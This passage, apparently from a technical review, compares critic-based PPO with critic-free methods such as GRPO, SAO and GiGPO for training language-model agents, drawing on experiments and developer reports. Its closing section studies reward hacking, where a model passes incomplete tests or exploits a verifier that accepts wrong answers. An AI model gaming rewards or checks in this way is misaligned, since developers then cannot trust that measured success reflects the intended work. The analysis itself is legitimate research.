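The critic's pretraining matters more for the smallest mathematics runs. With four rollouts per update, the policy trained on 3,200 rollouts, and the critic had already trained on another 3,200. PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points but therefore used twice as many rollouts. With 16 rollouts per update, pretraining added only a quarter to the total, and PPO still led by 1.9 points.

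Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time on terminal tasks, and the estimate doesn't count the processors that ran the sandboxes. Training with a critic can require fewer rollouts, which saves more compute when each rollout uses more compute relative to a training step.

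## Trials on long tasks with tools

Rollouts are especially compute-intensive when a model works as an agent. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and an action, such as a search or a shell command, and the environment replies with text. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that one attempt in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, can take 50 turns and over 20,000 tokens. The reward often arrives only at the end of the attempt.

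GRPO gives every token in a 50-turn rollout the same advantage, so if a good search leads to a bad purchase, the update makes both less likely. Environments can also respond at random, so differences in reward between rollouts can be partly due to luck.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In a synchronous training system, GPUs sit idle while the last few rollouts of a batch finish. An asynchronous system avoids this by generating rollouts and updating the policy at the same time. GRPO brings back some of the waiting, because it needs complete groups and attempts at agent tasks differ greatly in length. If finishing times followed an exponential distribution, the slowest of eight rollouts would take 2.7 times as long as the average one. The policy keeps changing while a group waits for its slowest rollout, so the finished rollouts go out of date.

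*Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in four-billion-parameter models with 128 rollouts per update. GRPO, which used groups of eight rollouts per prompt, trained on older data than a critic-based method that used one. A third method trained a critic from the first step and switched from groups to single rollouts partway through, but its data became fresher only after the switch. A critic therefore reduces the delay only by making groups unnecessary.

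The table shows how long 500 training steps took on eight GPUs. The tool task used the same kind of mathematics problems but let the model run Python code.

| Method | GPUs for training and generation | Mathematics | Mathematics with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
| Critic, one rollout per prompt | 4 and 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |

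With the GPUs split evenly, GRPO took 13 to 20 hours longer than the critic-based method. Giving GRPO more GPUs for generation closed most of that gap, leaving a difference of 10% to 13%. In mathematics, part of the remaining difference may come from GRPO's answers growing longer.

### One rollout per prompt

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) introduces SAO, a method that trains on each rollout as soon as it finishes. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 also used it. SAO has no group mean because it uses only one rollout per prompt, so it depends on its critic, which Hou and colleagues made several changes to improve.

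They pretrained the critic on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning, then updated it twice for every policy update so that it could keep up. They also froze its attention layers, because its gradients were much larger than the policy's and most of the excess came from those layers. The critic learned from the final reward, while the policy used *VAPO*'s length-adjusted λ with α = 1.5.

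GAE also needs a rule for text that the policy did not write. SAO skips it, linking the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{start of next action}) - V(\text{end of this action})$$

The critic still reads the tool's reply before predicting the value at the start of the next action, so useful information in the reply can raise the estimate. Skipping the reply's tokens also stops λ from shrinking the reward's weight at each token the policy didn't generate. At λ = 0.999, counting every token of a 2,000-token reply would reduce that weight by 86%.

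SAO also changes the clipping. The policy may be updated several times during one rollout, so there is no single old policy to compare the current one with. SAO therefore stores each token's probability when the token is generated and compares it with the current probability. In the mathematics runs, it ignored any token whose current probability was below 0.7 times or above six times the stored value.

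Ordinary PPO clipping leaves some of these tokens in the update. If a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen eightfold, PPO does not clip it and multiplies its gradient by eight, while SAO drops the token.

### Results with and without masking

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about three billion for each token. The model could run Python code when solving mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, it had up to 300 turns to fix each bug. Every method in the table used the same number of rollouts per update. "Masking" refers to SAO's rule for ignoring off-policy tokens.

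| Accuracy | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% | – |
| GRPO with masking | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 29.8% |

GRPO without masking collapsed at about step 160, and its scores come from before the collapse. An unmodified version of *VAPO*, which has a critic, collapsed at about step 90. GRPO with masking trained stably, so the critic was neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. Masking alone accounts for about two thirds to four fifths of the gap between ordinary GRPO and SAO on the mathematics benchmarks.

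The comparison with masked GRPO is better evidence about the critic. SAO led by about four points on each mathematics benchmark, although the two methods performed similarly until about step 400. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO led by 2.8 points, a difference of 14 bugs, and part of that lead could be chance.

Better credit assignment may account for only part of this lead. SAO trained on 128 different prompts per update, compared with GRPO's 16, and its data had less time to go stale. A batch of 128 rollouts is also small enough for a critic to have a clear advantage, as it did in Wei and colleagues' terminal trial.

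Hou and colleagues also changed parts of SAO separately:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Critic's attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Unmodified *VAPO* | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards, no critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

SAO scored below masked GRPO on one of the two benchmarks when either change to the critic was removed, so its lead seems to depend on training the critic carefully. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, although averaging 16 attempts per problem makes the scores steadier.

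The critic-free version in the last row scored slightly lower on AIME than the starting model. Its baseline came from an older policy's attempts at the same prompt. An outdated baseline normally only adds noise, so it is surprising that the run learned so little, and something else may have gone wrong.

Hou and colleagues call value pretraining essential, but they report no run without it.

### Starting without a trained critic

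Bai and colleagues tested that missing case because the pretrained critic was not public. Their reproduction, LiSAO, starts the critic as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains it alone for only ten steps. Like SAO, it uses single rollouts, masking and frozen attention, and skips tool output.

The critic was very poor when policy training began, with an explained variance of about −3 in mathematics and −5 on the tool task. If it had served only as a baseline, the advantages would have had about four and six times the variance that a constant baseline gives, respectively. Because LiSAO also bootstraps from the critic, the critic's errors could bias the update too. Explained variance reached zero at about step 30 in mathematics and step 36 on the tool task.

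On the tool task, LiSAO fell behind immediately. At step 25, it solved about 44% of training problems, compared with 55% for GRPO. It caught up by about step 137, while the critic's explained variance rose from 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200. This timing fits Bai and colleagues' explanation that a poor critic held back early training.

The explanation works less well in mathematics, where LiSAO kept pace with GRPO until about step 50 and fell behind only after explained variance had turned positive. At step 100, LiSAO solved 54% of training problems and GRPO solved 67%. LiSAO did not catch up until about step 400. Bai and colleagues suggest that a single-turn solution has little structure for a critic to use beyond what the group mean provides. That could explain why LiSAO did no better than GRPO, but not why it did so much worse. Bootstrapping may have been the problem, since explained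 variance can be positive while the critic's predictions within an answer remain poor.

Their remedy, Li²SAO, starts by sampling eight answers to each prompt and training the policy with GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict each answer's reward minus the group's mean. The critic can't improve these predictions just by recognising easy prompts, so it has to learn which answers to the same prompt succeed. An additional loss trains it to score correct answers above wrong ones.

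Training switches permanently to single rollouts and GAE once the critic has, for ten steps in a row, explained more than 20% of the variation within groups and ranked more than 65% of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order. If the critic hasn't met both conditions by step 150, training switches then anyway. The switch came at step 142 in mathematics and step 137 on the tool task.

The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

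| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | Tools, step 100 | Tools, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

GRPO ended with a higher score than LiSAO in ordinary mathematics and a lower one when the model could use tools. Both final gaps were under two points, and allowing several attempts per problem changes the comparison somewhat. Besides its critic, LiSAO had masking, while GRPO used ordinary clipping. Masking had made a large difference for Hou and colleagues, so LiSAO's small lead on the tool task may not come from its critic. GRPO did not collapse in these runs, perhaps because the model was smaller, the rollouts were shorter and the system discarded very old data.

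The same difference affects Li²SAO's results. At step 100 it led GRPO by 7.4 points in mathematics, but it had not yet switched, so the critic had played no part in the policy's updates. This lead must come from masking, other differences in training or chance. A run with groups and masking throughout would have helped isolate the effect of the switch.

Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to repair software, one general and one specialised in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, the general model scored 24.6% with GRPO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 27.2% with Li²SAO. It scored 25.8% with GSPO, a critic-free variant of GRPO that clips whole answers. The coding model's four scores fell between 52.8% and 54.2%, a difference of seven bugs. Without pretraining, a critic did not clearly improve on the best group method.

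### Collapses in games and web shopping

An earlier paper, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared PPO with λ = 1 and GRPO on small agent tasks, mostly using a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On Sokoban and a one-turn gambling task, both methods improved and then collapsed, but PPO collapsed later and reached a higher success rate. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake. Both methods did well on WebShop, where a larger, three-billion-parameter model succeeded fairly often from the start.

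Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO struggled on Frozen Lake because the game's randomness makes values hard to predict. Only a third of moves go in the intended direction. But this randomness also adds noise to GRPO's rewards, and Pan and colleagues later found that PPO did far better than GRPO on Frozen Lake with a larger model. Wang and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how well the small model's critic learned.

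As the runs collapsed, the model's reasoning became repetitive. In the gambling task, it went from making varied arguments about the two options to writing almost identical sentences. The spread of rewards often shrank before performance fell, so Wang and colleagues tried training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the data extended PPO's stable period from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse, so stability depended heavily on the choice of data even with a critic. GRPO benefited less from the filtering.

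*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the same training code with larger models. It tested ordinary PPO and a version whose critic makes one prediction per turn, after the environment's latest message. In that version, every token of the model's reply gets the same advantage, and clipping applies to the reply as a whole.

| Average reward | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
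| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO stayed stable, it performed about as well as ordinary PPO. The critic helped mainly by preventing training from collapsing. On Sokoban, both methods are listed as using 16 rollouts per prompt, so a wider variety of prompts probably doesn't explain PPO's stability there.

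Li and colleagues tried to repair GRPO on WebShop with three changes. Using more prompts with fewer rollouts each delayed the crash, but removing the division by the standard deviation and dropping the KL penalty hardly helped. Their conclusion that GRPO has a fundamental limitation on multi-turn tasks goes too far, because they did not try the masking that stabilised GRPO in Hou and colleagues' runs. PPO also needed careful tuning. The critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either rate could make training fail.

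It is unclear whether the critic should estimate values at every token or once per turn. Hou and colleagues found that turn-level values worked worse than token-level values in SAO. After 400 steps, the better turn-level version scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8% and 66.8% for the token-level version.

Different choices of λ may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 for ordinary PPO. When they treated each turn as a step, they could use λ = 0.9, which at the first of five turns still leaves 66% of the weight on the reward. SAO already bootstraps lightly at the token level by adjusting λ to length, so it has less to gain from larger steps.

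PPO can also use rewards that arrive during a task. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) assigns an intermediate turn's reward to the last token of that turn, and GAE passes it back to earlier tokens.

### Critic-free credit from repeated situations

Like VinePPO, Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, gives credit to individual steps without a critic. It relies on different rollouts often reaching the same situation, such as the same web page or room. It gathers every action taken from that situation and compares the discounted rewards that followed. Each action's total advantage is

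$$A = A^{\text{rollout}} + \omega A^{\text{step}}$$

where $A^{\text{rollout}}$ is the usual group advantage, $A^{\text{step}}$ compares actions from the same situation, and $\omega$ was 1 in the trials. The average reward after a repeated situation estimates its value, as a critic would, but GiGPO gets this estimate from rollouts it has already sampled.

Suppose one agent sees a page of search results, clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. Another agent on the same page clicks "next page" and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per action, the wrong click has a return of 0.86, the right click 0.95 and "next page" 0. Subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. GiGPO ranks the right click highest, but it still reinforces the wrong click because the agent later bought the right product.

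The example also shows a possible bias. The baseline for the wrong click includes the return from the agent's second visit to the page, which depends on what happened after that click. An unbiased baseline can't depend on the action it helps to judge. The method still did well in practice. The table shows success rates averaged over three seeds. The GiGPO results are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

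| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points, which is good evidence that step-level credit helps on these tasks. PPO trailed GRPO badly with the smaller model but led slightly with the larger one. All methods used the same training settings, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage because its critic can be sensitive to the learning rate.

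Unlike a critic, GiGPO adds almost no computation, with its extra steps taking about half a second in a six-minute training iteration. But it depends on situations repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct situations in a group came up more than once, partly because agents repeated themselves or went in circles. Two attempts to repair a large program may never leave the files in exactly the same state, in which case GiGPO provides no more information than GRPO.

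Approximate matching could help, but *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) states that it needs a reliable way to decide when two situations are equivalent. If one situation contains an error that the other lacks, comparing their outcomes will credit or blame the wrong action. *TAPO* (2026) also builds on GiGPO's step-level groups.

Better exploration can help with or without a critic. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate how much each step contributes to success, then used those estimates as temporary rewards to find new successful rollouts. The main policy trained on some of these rollouts, but with their actual final rewards. This raised success rates across the tested tasks by an average of 4.9 points for GRPO, 3.6 for GiGPO and 6.6 for PPO. PPO's large gain suggests that its critic had not made up for the shortage of successful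 attempts. The method also shows that a system can learn to evaluate steps without using a critic to compute advantages.

### When there is only one attempt

Group methods have a more basic problem when a model learns from real use. A person normally makes a request once and reacts to one answer, so the method has no other answers to compare it with.

Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training from cute to *chuunibyou* (the grandiose manner of a teenager who imagines having secret powers) and then to classical. The model chose one of several styles for each answer. A language model judge gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was good and in the preferred style.

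SAO adapted quickly after each change. Hou and colleagues compared it with a critic-free method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, regardless of prompt. That method recovered more slowly and reached lower rewards. They argue that its average still reflected the old preference after each change.

This explanation is doubtful if each update used 128 rollouts, as in the mathematics runs, because the average would then cover only about one update. The critic may have helped more by separating the choice of style from the quality of the writing. Once an answer has begun in the wrong style, a good critic predicts failure, so bootstrapping can assign most of the penalty to the opening words.

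The test shows that a critic can work where GRPO and RLOO can't form a group. But the preferences changed only twice and came from an automatic judge, and the running average was the only alternative tested. Other critic-free methods could also learn from single attempts, for example by averaging rewards across the current batch, as REINFORCE++ does, or by predicting each prompt's difficulty from similar earlier ones.

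## What developers report about their choices and failed runs

The largest models in the controlled trials had about 32 billion parameters, while developers' reports cover released models more than ten times that size. These reports show that a method can work at that scale, but they rarely show that the method was the reason a model did well, because a new release usually also changes the data, the starting model and the training software.

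### From InstructGPT to GRPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, made PPO with a critic the method for others to copy. Its largest policy had 175 billion parameters but its critic had only six billion, so the critic added little to memory use. The later complaint that a critic nearly doubles memory use applies only if the critic is as large as the policy.

Meta used PPO in training Llama 2 in 2023, then chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. It reported that DPO needed less compute at large scale and did better on instruction-following tests. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, and in January 2025 used it for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 showed that a model of that size could learn to reason well without a critic. In DeepSeek's own small comparison, however, PPO had done nearly as well as GRPO at λ = 1.

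### Kimi k1.5 and the value of a mistake

Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot AI published in the same month as R1, was also trained without a critic. Moonshot gave efficiency as one reason, and also hypothesised that a critic's credit assignment could discourage useful exploration. If a model takes a wrong step in a long solution but notices the mistake and still reaches the right answer, an accurate critic would penalise the wrong step because it lowered the chance of success. Moonshot argued that training should not discourage such attempts, since they teach the model to try things and recover from mistakes.

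In a hypothetical example, the chance of success is 0.5 before the wrong step, 0.3 after it, and 1 after the correction.

| Source of the advantage | Wrong step | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Perfect critic, λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Perfect critic, λ = 0 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

In this one rollout, only the bootstrapped critic penalises the mistake. But the policy recovers from it just 30% of the time, so over many rollouts the group mean gives the wrong step an average advantage of $0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = -0.2$, the same as the critic. Dropping the critic therefore makes the penalty noisier and doesn't protect useful mistakes.

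A weaker version of the argument may still hold. A critic measures how well the *current* policy recovers from mistakes, and a mistake lowers the expected reward less once the policy has learned to recover better. If training suppresses mistakes quickly, the policy gets less practice at correcting them. Moonshot did not test this, and a noisy penalty seems a poor way to provide that practice.

Kimi's update multiplies an answer's log-probability gradient by its reward minus the group's mean, and adds a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the policy and a reference model. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), both k1.5 and its successor K2 regularly reset the reference to the current policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training but not over the whole run. The same paper proves that a close relative of this algorithm,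 which replaces K2's optimiser with plain gradient descent and uses separate answers for the baseline and the update, converges to a near-optimal policy. This supports the view that a critic is unnecessary in principle, but the proof doesn't compare the number of rollouts needed with and without one. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion active for each token, so the approach has also worked at large scale.

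### ByteDance kept both

ByteDance's Seed team never settled on training with or without a critic. In March and April 2025 it published VC-PPO and VAPO, which use a critic, and DAPO, which does not. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, VAPO reached about 60% on AIME 2024 and DAPO 50%, though the two recipes differ in more than the critic. The report on Seed1.5-Thinking, the team's reasoning model of April 2025, presents VAPO and DAPO as parallel frameworks for training with and without a critic.

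That report also notes that training runs often crashed and that two runs could end as much as 10 points apart. Many of the gaps that developers cite in favour of one algorithm are smaller than that.

In September 2025 ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers through their screens, using PPO with a pretrained critic and length-adjusted λ. It reported higher and steadier rewards than with GRPO. So at least one large developer was training agents with a critic well before the change that drew public attention to the subject.

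### GLM-5.2 returns to a critic

That change came from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. *GLM-5* (February 2026) describes training without a critic throughout. The reasoning stage used GRPO with groups of 32, and the agent stage subtracted the mean reward of several attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward. On 13 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters and can read up to a million tokens. Z.ai had gone back to PPO with a critic for long tasks.

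According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the reason was that the tasks ran so long that the team divided individual attempts into pieces, which could not easily be averaged. The division comes from compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far when the context fills up, then continues from the summary. Machine Heart's *Is GRPO Obsolete?* adds that the pieces vary from a few tokens to dozens of steps, so comparing them within a group left much of the data unusable. A critic can instead assess each piece from its own text.

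A program can work around this difficulty by comparing whole attempts and giving every piece its attempt's advantage, since all the pieces of one attempt lead to the same final reward. It has to weight the pieces carefully, because attempts with more pieces can otherwise count for more. If a successful attempt with reward 1 has two pieces and a failed one with reward 0 has eight, the mean reward is 0.5 over attempts but 0.2 over pieces.

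This workaround can't assess the summaries separately from the rest of the attempt. Suppose a summary leaves out the name of the file that contains the bug. A critic might put the probability of success at 0.6 before the summary and 0.3 after it, and bootstrapping across the boundary would then penalise the summary. The group comparison penalises the summary only if the attempt fails, along with everything else in the attempt. This is a better argument for the critic than the claim that groups become impossible.

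In their own paper, Z.ai's Hou and colleagues, whose single-rollout method went into GLM-5.2's agent training, stress other reasons: a group must wait for its slowest attempt, and many real environments return only one attempt per request. They say much less about splitting attempts into pieces. These explanations are compatible, but waiting matters for any task whose attempts vary in length, while splitting matters only once attempts outgrow the context.

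Z.ai introduced these changes in stages. *GLM-5* reports that training ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since sampling, the same masking that later kept GRPO stable in Hou and colleagues' trial. Z.ai was therefore using this masking with group-based training four months before it released a model trained with a critic.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because the two share a base model. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6 to 28.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai used the same single-rollout method for both models and scaled it up with more varied environments. Both models were trained with a critic, so the improvement is not evidence of what training without one would have achieved.

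### What other recent reports name

Most other developers that name their method still train without a critic. DeepSeek kept GRPO for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, with extra rules for off-policy data. Mistral used a modified GRPO for its reasoning model Magistral in June 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team replaced GRPO with its own GSPO in July 2025. MiniMax introduced an objective called CISPO with MiniMax-M1 in June 2025 and still used it for M2.5 in February 2026, adding rewards during the task to help with credit assignment over long contexts. A summary of *QwenLong L1.5 Post Training Recipe for Long Context Reasoning* gives the usual reason for omitting the critic, which is that a learned value function is too computationally demanding when inputs are very long.

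*K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026 by the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and unrelated to Kimi K2, contrasts with GLM-5.2. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and learned search, office work and tool use with a variant of GRPO that compares complete multi-turn attempts.

| Model | Date | Method | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | June 2025 | Modified GRPO | No |
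| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Group mean, squared log-ratio penalty | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Modified GRPO | No |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | CISPO | No |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | GRPO; group mean for agents | No |
| GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | June and August 2026 | Single rollouts, PPO-style | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | GRPO variant | No |

The two approaches to agents may not conflict, since each could be sensible for the batch size it was used with. *K2-Horizon* used batches of 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts, with 8 to 128 per prompt, while Hou and colleagues tested their critic with batches of 128. In Wei and colleagues' terminal trial, PPO led at a batch size of 128, but the lead had disappeared by 2,048. However, Z.ai's production runs may not have used the same batch sizes as the published experiments.

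OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published which algorithms they use to train their current flagship models. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic described using PPO, and in 2024 Google trained its first open Gemma models with a variant of REINFORCE. Machine Heart reports that some developers think OpenAI and Anthropic probably use critics today. This is a guess, and the 2022 papers are too old to support it much.

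The algorithm's name also covers less of the training than it used to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models and then merging their skills by on-policy distillation, in which a single student writes answers and learns to match the specialists' next-token probabilities. Research notes on *Kimi K3* describe nine such specialists and the same kind of merger. In the version used for *GLM-5*, the advantage of each token is

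$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. Every token gets its own feedback without a critic or a group of answers to compare, so *GLM-5* could use one answer per prompt at this stage. However, this method requires a trained teacher, and the feedback measures agreement with that teacher rather than whether the token helped earn a reward.

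### When the answers become too similar

Developers of critic-free systems have been fairly open about their failed runs, and one of the problems they report most often is entropy collapse. The policy becomes so certain of each next token that its answers are nearly the same, which leaves nothing new to compare during training.

The DAPO team traced this partly to clipping. Under the usual limit, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round does not improve the training objective any further. At that rate, a token at 0.01 would need at least 22 rounds to reach 0.5. DAPO left the lower limit unchanged and raised the upper limit to 28%, which cuts the minimum to 16 rounds. Rare tokens could then become more likely before common ones crowded them out.

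In the DAPO team's tests on AIME 2024, ordinary GRPO scored 30% and the full DAPO recipe scored 50%. Of the 20 points gained, the new limit added two, and replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward added eight. The team introduced the changes one after another, so the order may have affected how much each appeared to add.

A critic would not have removed the clipping problem, because PPO clips in the same way. *VAPO* has a critic and still adopted the higher limit. But a policy trained with a critic can still learn from the uniform groups.

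*K2-Horizon* reports a collapse with another apparent cause. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, lose its randomness when training began from a late checkpoint. In response, the developers alternated between mathematics and coding. They also added a small reward for uncertainty for two of the large model's specialists. Better credit assignment probably would not have replaced either measure. An accurate critic might even speed up the loss of variety by identifying the best-looking continuation sooner.

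### When the network changes its route

Many of these models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. The Qwen team found that this makes the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities unreliable. In a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, a single gradient update changed about 10% of the experts that the network used for the same answer. A token's probability could then jump because the token took a different route, rather than because training had made it more or less suitable. GRPO runs did not converge normally unless the team recorded the original routes and forced the network to reuse them.

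GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so unrelated jumps largely cancel. If the logarithms of the token ratios varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 1,000 tokens would vary by only about 0.006. GSPO then clips or keeps the answer as a unit, and the Qwen team no longer needed to replay the routes.

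PPO multiplies its advantages by the same unstable token ratios, so adding a critic does not prevent the instability. The fix, GSPO, does not rule out a critic, because the Qwen team also gives a version that accepts a different advantage for each token.

### When clipping removes the turning points

MiniMax objected to how clipping affected words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a correction in a long solution. These words were rare in the base model. MiniMax made 16 updates on each batch of rollouts, and the first update often raised the words' probabilities past the clipping limit, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates.

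CISPO, which *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) credits to MiniMax-M1, limits a token's weight without dropping the token. Suppose a token has a positive advantage and its probability has tripled. PPO with a limit of 1.2 gives it no gradient. A CISPO cap of 2 would multiply its gradient by 2 instead of 3. In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps.

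This matters for Kimi's argument because models use these words to recover from mistakes. A critic might correctly give "Wait" a large positive advantage, but that advantage won't affect the policy if the clipping rule sets the token's gradient to zero.

Developers have had stable runs with quite different rules. *K2-Horizon* caps the ratio at 2 and keeps the token, much like CISPO, while *GLM-5* drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. The reports don't compare these choices under equal conditions.

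### When two programs disagree about the same model

Large training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This makes the training data off-policy even if the parameters have not changed since the text was generated.

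MiniMax-M1's rewards failed to grow because of such a mismatch. MiniMax traced it to the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and fixed it by computing that layer with 32-bit numbers.

*GLM-5* reports a more sudden failure. The model uses sparse attention, in which each new token attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens. Fast selection routines sometimes chose different tokens for the same input. Performance and the policy's entropy fell drastically after only a few training steps. A slightly slower, deterministic routine solved the problem. As a further safeguard, the reasoning stage ignored any token whose probabilities under the two programs differed by more than a factor of two.

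These runs used fresh data and large groups, so stale rollouts and a noisy baseline are poor explanations for the failure. A critic would have been trained on the same answers, and its estimates would have gone into the same faulty update. This is also a reason to be careful with reports that an algorithm "collapsed". If a developer had switched to PPO and replaced the selection routine in the same week, they could easily have credited the critic with the fix.

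### When part of a group goes missing

In agent training, an attempt can also fail because the sandbox crashes, which has nothing to do with the policy's skill. Scoring the attempt as zero would penalize the policy for the crash, so developers discard it, which leaves its group one attempt short.

When some attempts in a group crash, *GLM-5* replaces them with copies of valid attempts if more than half the group survived, and otherwise drops the group. *K2-Horizon* drops the whole group in every such case. Its developers argue that crashes are more common in long or tool-heavy attempts, so the survivors would give a biased baseline.

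Their concern is reasonable, but dropping incomplete groups doesn't seem to address it. If attempts crash independently, those in a complete group have the same distribution as the survivors of an incomplete one, because both are attempts that happened not to crash. Dropping groups mainly reduces the weight of prompts that often cause crashes, and it wastes data. With a 1% crash rate, 72% of groups of 32 would be complete, but only 28% of groups of 128, the size that *K2-Horizon* used for tool use.

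Attempts in the same group also need identical conditions. *K2-Horizon* varies the names and descriptions of tools so that the policy doesn't memorise them, but it has to give every attempt in a group the same version. Otherwise, differences in reward could reflect the wording.

A critic would have helped here, because training on single rollouts loses only the attempt that crashed, and a critic can read the tool descriptions and adjust its prediction. It would not remove the bias against attempts that tend to crash, since those would still be missing from the data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar bias when a system restarts interrupted answers from the beginning. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the policy learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek saved every token as the model generated it and resumed from the last saved token, which works with or without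 a critic.

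## Whether dropping the critic changes reward hacking

Faulty data can mislead a policy trained with or without a critic, and it seems that faulty rewards can too. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the developers wanted it to measure. For example, a program might pass incomplete tests and still be wrong, or a reward model might favour long answers over good ones.

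### Why the critic should make no difference

PPO with λ = 1, RLOO and Dr. GRPO all estimate the gradient of the same expected reward, up to a constant factor. The critic changes how noisy the estimate is, but not which answers earn the reward. If a wrong answer earns as much as a correct one, all three methods give the model the same incentive to produce it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this question for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It assumes that the automatic check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and that training follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. If $p_G$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ is the probability of a wrong answer that the check accepts, the expected reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, which does not depend on how the total divides between the two.

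In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer, and the policy has a separate adjustable score for each. Exact gradient ascent then gives

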